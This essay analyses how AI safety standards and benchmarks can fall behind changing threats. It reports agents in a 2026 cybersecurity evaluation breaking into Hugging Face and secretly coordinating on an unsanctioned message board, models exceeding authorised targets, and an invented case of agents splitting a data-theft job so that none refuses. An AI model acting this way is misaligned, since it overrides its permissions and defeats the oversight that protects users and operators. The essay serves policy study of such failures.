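The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter, written by independent experts, for companies that develop the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to assess every such model for four risks:

- **Weapons:** helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials.
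- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider research, incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and information from the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies. It then decides which of the risks are "systemic", meaning that they are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. It must analyse any risk that qualifies in the same way as the four named ones.

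The list can therefore grow without anyone rewriting the code, but the company decides what to add. Some serious harms may not qualify. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly can harm many people, but a company could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced models because much weaker ones do the same. Other parts of the AI Act cover recruitment software.

The code requires companies to use methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but does not prescribe particular test questions. When companies elicit a model's capabilities, they must at least match what the expected misusers could achieve, give the model the tools it would have in use, and minimise the risk of sandbagging. These rules directly address premise 3. For premise 1, companies must consider collusion between AI models as a possible source of risk, but this does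 not require them to test many agents together.

The code describes one attacker in unusual detail. Companies must protect their models from theft by a group roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This definition excludes hostile governments, but companies must also consider other attackers they expect. The figures could go out of date, as the GSM designers' assumption about the cost of a false base station did, especially if AI makes hacking cheaper.

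Companies also set their own pass marks. For each of the four named risks, a company defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It has to explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, add a safety margin and report its reasoning to the AI Office. Two companies could still reach different verdicts on identical models. A company can use a lenient pass mark as long as the AI Office does not challenge its justification, whereas it would have to persuade a committee to put one in a technical standard.

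The code also has a shortcut that resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The company can then skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access. The older model may have been on the market before the code existed, much as early devices became predicates without a systematic assessment. But a model released since then can serve as the reference only if it has been through the full assessment, so long chains of comparisons like the one behind DePuy's metal hip should not arise.

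### China's question banks

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is much more specific. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. State institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek drafted it. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but officials can use it when registering services that might influence public opinion.

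An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
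| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

A second appendix describes how to test for the 31 risks. The main question bank should have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

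Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit stops a chatbot from passing by refusing everything, which would earn full marks on the hypothetical poison benchmark. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics.

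The 90 per cent mark is also in the main text, while both appendices are "for reference". Like the old oximeter test, the mark combines very different errors into one number. A chatbot that answered all 50 questions on terrorism and extremism badly and the other 1,950 well would score 97.5 per cent on the whole bank. It could also answer all 20 such questions in the refusal bank, refuse the other 480 and still score 96 per cent.

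The standard says testers should update the questions at least once a month and a separate list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords at least once a week, far more often than ISO revises any standard. But it also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then test them again. It does not explicitly require this bank to be separate from the one for the formal assessment. If a company uses the same questions for both, the standard in effect encourages it to design its chatbot to pass the test.

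The 31 risks are nearly all about what a service produces. The list does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, although the entry on national security could cover some requests for help with weapons or hacking. Outside the question banks, the Chinese standard does require companies to monitor for malicious inputs and check their models for backdoors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, writes that China's generative AI standards reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questions how closely companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models (CSET, 2025).

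### AILuminate's 12 hazards

The industry consortium MLCommons designed its chatbot benchmark, AILuminate, to give buyers and regulators a grade they can understand. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which sorts harmful answers into 12 categories:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm.
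- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, intellectual property, privacy, defamation and hate.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes a 2024 trial version that had 13 categories but tested only seven. In version 1.0, the tester sends a single text prompt, a group of AI models judges the answer, and people check a small share of the judgments. The threat model is therefore close to that of the hypothetical poison benchmark, but with more kinds of harm. It excludes attackers who spread a request over a long conversation and agents that take harmful actions. MLCommons also excludes bias because it believes bias shows up only over longer or repeated exchanges.

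The definitions make some categories easier to pass than they sound. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines unqualified medical or legal advice as advice without a disclaimer. A chatbot can therefore give poor advice and still pass if it adds a warning, which a careless user may ignore, and does not call something dangerous categorically safe.

All the grades except the top one compare the chatbot with a reference system. If the reference system gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of the 12,000 secret prompts, a chatbot that gives between 60 and 180 harmful answers is rated "Good". Above 180 it is rated "Fair", and above 360 "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1 per cent, or about 12 answers. MLCommons explains that "Good" means competitive "given the present state of the art". This relative scale can become stricter as the industry improves,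 if MLCommons updates the reference system. But it is a poor measure of weaknesses that all chatbots share, because the reference system will probably have them too.

MLCommons is filling some of the gaps. Its draft companion test measures how much worse a chatbot does when prompts contain jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around its safeguards, including some that use images. MLCommons (2026) has also drafted principles for testing agents and plans to choose the order of tasks in a "market-centered" way, starting with systems close to real use. That makes sense for buyers, but dangers that first appear inside companies' own laboratories could be tested late.

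### The three documents side by side

| | EU code | GB/T 45654-2025 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The most advanced general-purpose models | Generative AI services for the public | General-purpose chatbots |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Named | Not named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Left out |
| Discrimination | Only if the company finds a systemic risk | Nine categories | Hate, but not bias |
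| Political content | Large-scale manipulation | Subversion, separatism and similar content | Voting advice without a disclaimer |
| Elicitation | At least as good as a likely misuser's | Questions from the bank | One text prompt |
| Who sets the pass mark | The company | The standard | MLCommons, relative to a reference system |
| How new threats enter | The company must look for them | Monthly new questions within 31 categories | New versions |

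Some of these differences are reasonable. A model's developer is well placed to test whether the model could help build a weapon, while a chatbot's operator can more easily check what it tells the public. The documents therefore partly complement each other, but only if somebody applies all the tests that matter for a given product.

The table also shows that a test can go out of date in two ways. Its questions may become too familiar, which monthly updates can fix, or a new kind of harm may fall outside its categories. Four of the 31 Chinese risks are catch-all entries, such as "other types of discriminatory content". These allow the list to cover new kinds of content, but it cannot easily cover an agent that breaks into a computer. The EU code can cover such threats more easily, but it has no fixed questions that two laboratories could both use to compare results.

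That makes it harder to turn the EU code's approach into a harmonised standard, since the Commission's assessors look for reproducible, objective tests. AILuminate fits those criteria better. MLCommons presents its benchmarks as the precise measurements that put ISO's broad requirements into practice, and it is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned standard on what makes a good benchmark.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

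AILuminate's narrow threat model is typical of safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the risks it covered, how it measured them and how its scores related to real use.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Test only risks defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail results | 166 (79%) |
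| Use single, isolated exchanges | 143 (68%) |
| Use fixed data | 186 (89%) |
| Distinguish between more and less severe harm | 36 (17%) |

Of the 40 benchmarks that went beyond predefined risks, 33 searched for new examples of a known kind of risk, for instance by generating new attacks with software. Five covered well-known problems from other AI research that safety tests usually leave out. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. One of these tested several AI models together, which can reveal herding, where models copy one another's behaviour.

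The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as a rough guide. The figure for fixed data is also partly a matter of definition, because a benchmark normally has a fixed set of tasks. The review does not cover expert attack exercises or trials with users, so it does not show that AI evaluation as a whole is this narrow. But benchmarks are the easiest kind of evaluation for standards bodies to adopt, so their narrowness matters more than would be expected from their number alone.

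Yu and colleagues also show how little a failure rate reveals about harm without information on use. They propose a simple adjustment:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Yu and colleagues use the example of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. It refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content, so it complied about seven times as often with the latter. In a sample of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of requests and sexual content 5.93 per cent. Multiplying the compliance rates by these frequencies gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content, a ratio of around 800. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from the paper's own inputs.) Risk also depends on how much harm each answer does,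 and one bad answer to a suicidal user may do more harm than many unwanted pornographic ones.

The risk a product poses to the public also depends on how many people use it, so two products can get the same result on a safety test and pose very different risks. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic each responded inadequately in 12.5 per cent of scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, and does not measure actual injuries.

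*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, had earlier raised a different doubt about what safety benchmarks measure. It compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities and found that the two rose together on many benchmarks. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The individual results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern much older models.

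### Why developers leave benchmarks unchanged

A benchmark with fixed data can stay useful if somebody replaces the data from time to time. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five developers of safety benchmarks whether they did this. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

All five developers knew that benchmarks go out of date. One mentioned bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, a kind of harmful content that had recently become common. Another described trying to keep up with online communities that repeatedly found new ways around safeguards. Their more immediate worry was that AI companies would train their models on the published questions, or that all models would soon score too well for the test to distinguish between them. The developer who made updates estimated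 an expiry date for each new set of questions.

The others lacked the money, the data or a reason to update. One had planned to maintain a benchmark but gave up because they couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. This suggests that adoption into a standard could help, since developers would know their work mattered and might get paid to maintain it. But adoption could also make updates harder if companies that had built their products around the old questions objected to new ones.

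Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, and those they interviewed worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, so they may not represent people who test for risks such as weapons or loss of control. The participants' accounts do fit the larger review, in which most benchmarks relied on fixed data.

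The participants who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to check their own products. They relied on internal tests that drew on expert attacks, user logs and complaints. One participant described these tests as constantly adapting. Companies rarely publish such tests, so the evaluations most likely to reflect current threats are also the hardest for standards committees and other outsiders to examine.

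## The argument that standards will freeze AI threat models, premise by premise

Companies can rewrite their private tests within weeks, but a standards committee can only adopt a test that somebody has written down and shared. The law may then hold AI developers to tests for yesterday's threats. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. Firms with a stake in the results shape the test methods.
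2. AI standards will contain specific tests.
3. Legal force makes those tests costly to change.
4. Developers will design their systems to pass them.
5. Threats change faster than standards do.

If all five hold, a pass will gradually stop being good evidence that a system is safe.

The conclusion could be true even if firms neither influenced the tests nor designed their products to pass them. A fixed test that is hard to replace goes out of date when threats change, as GSM's security did. Industry influence and designing to the test make the problem worse, because they give firms a reason to defend the old test and make results on it improve faster than the products do.

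### Premise 1: firms shape the test methods

About half the experts on JTC 21 come from business, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard for generative AI. A company can also influence a test without sitting on a committee, as a 2026 dispute over the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 showed.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark of the same name in March. It puts an AI agent into unfamiliar, game-like environments, where the agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In July, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to that setup. OpenAI's two settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it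 off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that a standard setup without any company's own settings keeps comparisons fair.

By September the foundation was publishing results from both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one adapted to OpenAI's software. ARC Prize does not say that OpenAI's complaint prompted the change. Even if it did, this looks like ordinary influence, because OpenAI had a reasonable point about how its model works in practice, and ARC Prize kept the standard setup and labels each score.

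In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would have the opposite interest. If a model could do 99.9 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in one setup and 62.7 per cent in another, it would look safer in the second, so its developer would have a reason to argue for that setup. A committee without its own testers might not realise how much the choice of setup matters.

Firms clearly influence AI tests, but there is much less evidence that they have steered one against the public interest. The best-documented attempt, the push to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, failed.

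### Strict tests as a barrier to rivals

Large developers may prefer strict tests to weak ones. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out that powerful companies in other industries have promoted complex standards to make it harder for competitors to enter the market. A required evaluation costing €2 million per model would equal 0.02 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns €10 billion, and 20 per cent for one that earns €10 million. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden.

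So far, large AI developers have mostly argued in public against detailed rules. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about a proposed California safety law that the immaturity of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A company could still change its strategy once it has built an expensive testing department that its rivals lack.

The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* warns that industry interests sometimes allege capture to defeat a regulation they dislike. A large firm, for example, could oppose a demanding test by saying it would hurt small firms. One way to judge such a claim is to ask whether the expensive part of the test finds dangers that a cheaper test would miss.

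A test can become stricter without covering new threats. A committee could require a chatbot to refuse 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 95 per cent and still test only requests from lone users who ask openly. Large firms that had paid to meet the higher mark would then have reason to keep the test, both to protect their investment and because meeting it would be expensive for newcomers.

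### Premise 2: standards will contain specific tests

China's standard already specifies how many questions to ask about each risk. MLCommons is helping ISO and IEC with their planned standard on benchmarks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Singapore has proposed a baseline set of required safety tests. Some benchmark makers also want governments to pay attention to their work. Abdu and Jacobs quote the ARC Prize Foundation's description of benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

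But most AI rules are much vaguer than China's. The first European standard cited for high-risk AI covers a company's management processes, and the EU code for advanced models leaves the choice of tests to the developer. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* describes a similar approach in California's SB 53. This law requires large developers to assess four kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
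- autonomous cyberattacks
- AI systems committing murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own
- AI systems evading the control of their developers or users

A developer still has to decide how to measure each of these. The survey of twenty jurisdictions found 23 provisions that set up safety institutes, testing toolkits and the like without imposing a duty on anyone.

A rule that doesn't specify a test cannot freeze one, but it may let a developer pick a test that its model will pass. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies can choose evaluations strategically because there is so little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five suitable tests. If the results are independent, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, and the developer can report that one. Real tests overlap, so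 the chance would usually be lower, but it would still be well above 20 per cent.

The developer may also be able to choose which version of the model to report on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) want companies to test and report on each model before and after they add safeguards. The first result shows what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

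*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. A company could then no longer pass by withholding information.

Vague rules can go out of date too, though more slowly. SB 53's list omits large-scale manipulation, which the EU code names, and a regulator who wanted to add it might have to wait for legislators to act. If a rule requires only suitable methods, companies may also settle on one familiar benchmark out of habit. For now, specific tests appear mainly in the Chinese standard, and vagueness is the more immediate problem in Europe and the United States.

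### Premise 3: legal force makes tests costly to change

Replacing a test that a law relies on can take years, because a committee has to agree on a new one and a public authority has to adopt it. The cigarette test shows how long a method can stay in law after a stricter alternative exists.

Certificates can prolong an old test's effects. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes a draft of the Act under which certificates for high-risk systems would last up to five years. A company that got one the day before a better test came into force could have relied on the old result for almost five years. The draft did allow authorities to suspend or withdraw certificates, and it required a new assessment whenever a company substantially modified its system. AI companies update their products often, so many would have needed a new assessment sooner. But the discovery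 of a new way to attack an unchanged product would not have triggered one.

ARC-AGI-3 had no legal force, and its owners began publishing a second kind of result within about two months of OpenAI's complaint. A standards committee would probably have needed much longer. But neglect can freeze a test as effectively as law can. Most of the benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed had never updated their benchmarks, though no law stopped them.

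How hard a standard is to change also depends on what the legal text fixes. Under China's standard, testers can add questions every month, but the standard would have to be revised to cover a different kind of AI system.

### The claim that evaluations keep the law away

Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that evaluations help companies avoid binding law altogether. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how companies claim both that the science of evaluation is rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and that it is too new to support detailed legislation. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, while legislation is still put off until the science matures.

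*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence of industry pressure. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including consortia that set standards without other interested parties, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common argument against regulation, found in 16 per cent of the articles, was that it stifles innovation. The argument closest to the one Yew and Judge describe, that technology should mature before governments regulate it, was rare.

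These counts are at best a rough guide. Two people labelled each article separately, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and having none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Birhane and colleagues also say that they cannot tell from their results whether any mechanism affected a regulation, and they say little about evaluations in particular.

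The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes the strongest version of the complaint. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The author argues that outside evaluators depend on companies for access to models, and that their work shifts the burden of proof, so that the public has to show a system is dangerous instead of companies having to show it is safe. The author also argues that evaluations are of little use without laws that require action on bad results, and draw effort away from campaigns for such laws.

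Readers replied that such laws do exist, naming the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among others. One wrote that evaluators had often helped get them passed. Another argued that laws are easier to pass when organisations that can enforce them are already operating, because legislators then only have to make a voluntary practice compulsory. These are website comments, not studies, but the existence of the laws is easy to check and weakens the claim that evaluations have prevented regulation.

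Yew and Judge's narrower claim is better supported. Companies did argue against detailed law on the grounds that evaluation was immature, though nobody has shown that a particular law failed because of this. The companies' argument may also be partly correct. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which calls for compulsory evaluations by evaluators the companies do not choose, also recommends phasing in requirements as the science matures. Yew and Judge do not say that evaluations are ineffective.

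The two complaints can both be right if they apply at different times. A company might first offer its own test as a reason to delay legislation, and legislators might later adopt that test because it is the only one in wide use. Abdu and Jacobs describe conditions that would favour this. They write that evaluations in other fields check whether a product meets an agreed standard, while in AI the evaluations have come first and taken the place of such standards.

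### Premise 4: developers will design to the test

Carmakers designed cars to the old driving cycle for years, and AI developers have at least as much opportunity to design models to a benchmark. They can train a model on the benchmark's questions, sometimes by accident when published questions end up in the text they collect from the internet.

Secret questions reduce this problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes private tasks that competitors do not see in advance, and GPT-6 Astra earned its 99.9 per cent on unpublished ARC Prize tasks. In one adapted run, the model used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain that, so a much better score can reflect a real improvement.

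But keeping a test's questions secret does not hide its form. If developers know that a safety test uses single typed requests, they can train a chatbot to be especially careful with those and neglect how it behaves in long conversations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers decide in advance how many attempts an attacker gets, and report results for single attempts, repeated attempts and longer exchanges. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls for recurring tests tailored to each use, with a chance for the people affected to contest decisions. Such tests would be harder to prepare for, but their results would be harder to compare and they would be more expensive to run.

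The best objection to this premise is that developers do more than standards require. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, OpenAI had a new internal test based on the incident, sooner than any standards committee could have written and adopted one. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, without the usual safeguards GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

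The result is encouraging, but the company that built the model also wrote the test and reported the score. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that internal testing has three weaknesses even when companies mean well. Companies have a commercial reason to confirm that a product is ready instead of looking hard for faults. Their testers can miss problems because they know the system too well. Companies also test mostly before release, though some attacks appear only afterwards.

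Developers will probably design to any test that gives them a legal advantage. How much harm this does depends on what else they test. A frozen standard may matter little if a company has a good internal testing programme, but it may matter a great deal to the customers of a company that does only what the standard requires.

### Premise 5: threats change faster than standards

The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly AI models can overtake a test. The benchmark's designers had checked that people could solve every environment.

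| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Score tripled in OpenAI's own runs |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the November result as the first perfect score. In the adapted setup, the benchmark was therefore nearly exhausted within six months, whereas an ISO standard takes about three years to develop. The previous benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-2, lasted longer, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning score in its annual competition still rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year.

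SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, stopped being useful for different reasons. According to Epoch AI's page on it, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The exposure in training is a form of ageing, but the incorrect rejections are a fault in the test, which might have gone unnoticed for longer if models had still been failing most of the problems.

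These benchmarks measure ability, so they are only indirect evidence about threats. Harm also depends on whether somebody wants to cause it, whether they have access to the model and how good the defences are. A model that gets better at puzzles might only help the same attackers do the same things a little faster, in which case the old threat model would still be correct. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that a change in ability does not establish a change in safe behaviour. Designers also make ability tests hard on purpose, to leave room for improvement, so a rapid rise in scores is partly what they intended. ARC Prize says its environments have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world.

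Even so, a model's ability affects which attacks an attacker can afford, and GSM's security failed because of an assumption about cost. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. ExploitBench is closer to a real threat than puzzles are, but a benchmark has no defenders who notice an attack and respond.

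The Hugging Face break-in is more direct evidence because it happened. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A test of one chatbot's answers could not have revealed this. But it was a single incident in an unusual setting, and it does not show how often such threats will appear.

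Some threats also change slowly. People have long wanted to poison others, for example, and chatbots should still refuse to help them in ten years. The premise is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks and systems that act on their own. It is least convincing for harmful answers to simple questions, although the ways people disguise those questions keep changing.

When models all score near the top of an ability test, everyone can see that it no longer distinguishes between them. A safety test that every system passes may be equally outdated, but the result looks like evidence that the systems are safe.

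### A chatbot test applied to a team of agents

An invented case shows how the premises could work together. In 2027 a committee starts writing a test for "AI systems that respond to users". A laboratory sends a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with fraud, hacking and violence, and the chatbot passes if it refuses at least 99 per cent. The threat model is one person asking one chatbot for dangerous information, which is reasonable for many products of the time. The standard appears in 2030, and a law presumes that any system that passes is safe enough to sell.

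By then a company is selling a team of 50 agents that runs a client's computer network. All 50 are copies of one model, which refuses 998 of the 1,000 requests. The team responds to users, so it falls within the standard, and it passes.

Suppose a dishonest employee asks the team to copy customers' bank details to an outside address. One agent divides the work into small jobs: find the database, write a program to read it, test a connection, schedule a transfer. Each agent sees only its own job, which looks like routine maintenance. No agent receives a request like the 1,000 in the test, so none refuses.

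Agents can also cause damage without a dishonest employee. Suppose each agent does 20 jobs a day, for a team total of 1,000, and each job carries a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent will exceed its permissions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the agents copy one another, days with errors may be rarer, but many agents may make errors at once. The test measures none of this, because it records what a chatbot writes rather than what an agent does.

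The standard applied to the new product because its wording was broad, much as manufacturers used an old wear test for a new kind of artificial hip. The company has not cheated, and this could have happened without anyone capturing the committee. The company may know about the problem and test for it privately. If it doesn't test for it, the law gives it little reason to start, and a client who sees the certificate may not ask about the problem.

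The pass still has some value because it shows that the agents will usually refuse a person who openly asks one of them for help with a crime, and such people still exist in 2030. The argument's conclusion is therefore a little too strong, since an old test can remain good evidence about the old threat even when it provides almost none about the new one.

A newer test might not fully solve the problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart's sequel to *Declare and Justify*, argues that evaluations cannot establish the upper limit of a system's abilities or reliably assess the risks from AI that acts on its own. The committee could test teams of agents for permission errors and still miss what the agents do in a situation it had not imagined. But it would at least test the kind of product the company sells.

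### Whether an old shared test is better than none

An outdated shared test may be better than no shared test. A shared test lets buyers and regulators compare products, and forces careless companies to do at least some checking. Without one, each company could choose its own test and publish only the good results.

The earlier numerical example about proxy tasks suggests when this is true. In that example, a reassuring result on a good test would cut a regulator's estimate of the danger from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, while the same result on a weaker test would cut it only to about 14 per cent. A good test that becomes as weak as the second one with age is therefore still informative.

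If the regulator does not notice the change, it will still take a reassuring result to mean a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Of every 1,000 models with such a result, it would expect about 50 to be dangerous, when the true number would be about 140. If it cancels inspections or allows riskier uses because of the lower figure, the public could end up worse off than with no test. An old test is therefore worth keeping as long as the people who rely on it know what it no longer covers. A presumption of conformity makes that harder, because it gives a pass the same legal benefit however old the test is.

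## Sunset and revision clauses, and other ways to keep a test current

An end date is the simplest way to stop an old test from carrying the same legal benefit as a new one. Legislators and standards bodies can also order a review, react to events, or take away a standard's legal effect while leaving the text on sale. These rules differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Example |
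|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The standard or law lapses on a set date | An American National Standard loses that status after ten years without renewal |
| Review clause | It stays in force | The European Commission must evaluate the AI Act every four years |
| Event trigger | It stays in force until a listed event, such as a serious accident, starts a review | Developers that sign the EU code for advanced AI models must reassess a model if new evidence undermines their earlier conclusion |
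| Withdrawal of legal effect | It keeps its legal force until an authority ends it | The Commission removes a harmonised standard from the *Official Journal* |

### How old is the threat model in force?

Suppose a committee chooses its threat model when it starts drafting, publishes the standard L years later and replaces it every T years. The threat model is L years old on the day of publication and L + T years old on the day a new edition replaces it. Its average age while in force is halfway between the two:

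average age = L + T/2

| Drafting lag (L) | New edition every (T) | Average age | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5 years | 8.5 years | 11 years |
| 6 years | 2 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 4 years | 5 years | 6.5 years | 9 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 3.5 years | 6 years |

Frequent renewal does little to keep a test current if drafting stays slow. If drafting takes six years, even monthly editions would each be based on a threat model about six years old.

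The six-year lag is close to the European average. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) found that a harmonised standard takes six years in total, including three for drafting and reaching consensus. It also found that most of the harmonised standards cited at the time were more than five years old. The six years include the time the Commission spends writing its request. The committee may not yet have chosen a threat model during that time, so the true lag could be a year or two shorter.

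The formula also assumes that every edition has a fresh threat model and that work on the next edition starts before the last one comes out. With a six-year lag and a new edition every two years, a committee would have three editions in progress at once. If it can work on only one at a time, T cannot be shorter than L, and the average age is at least nine years.

The formula also treats the threat model as new when drafting begins. It may be older, because the European Commission's request for the AI Act standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), defines the state of the art as established knowledge accepted as good practice and does not require the latest experimental research.

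Age is also only a rough guide to harm, because some threats change much more slowly than others.

### Reviews that leave the old test in force

ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years. National bodies vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it, and the standard stays in force if the review is late. Even a revision may leave the threat model unchanged. ISO published five editions of its smoking-machine standard between 1977 and 2012, and the fifth still left the filter holes open. If a committee reconsiders its threat model only in every second edition, T rises from five years to ten, and with a six-year lag the average age rises to 11.

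Article 112 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It may propose amendments after these reviews, but the reviews do not require anyone to check whether the tests in a cited standard are out of date.

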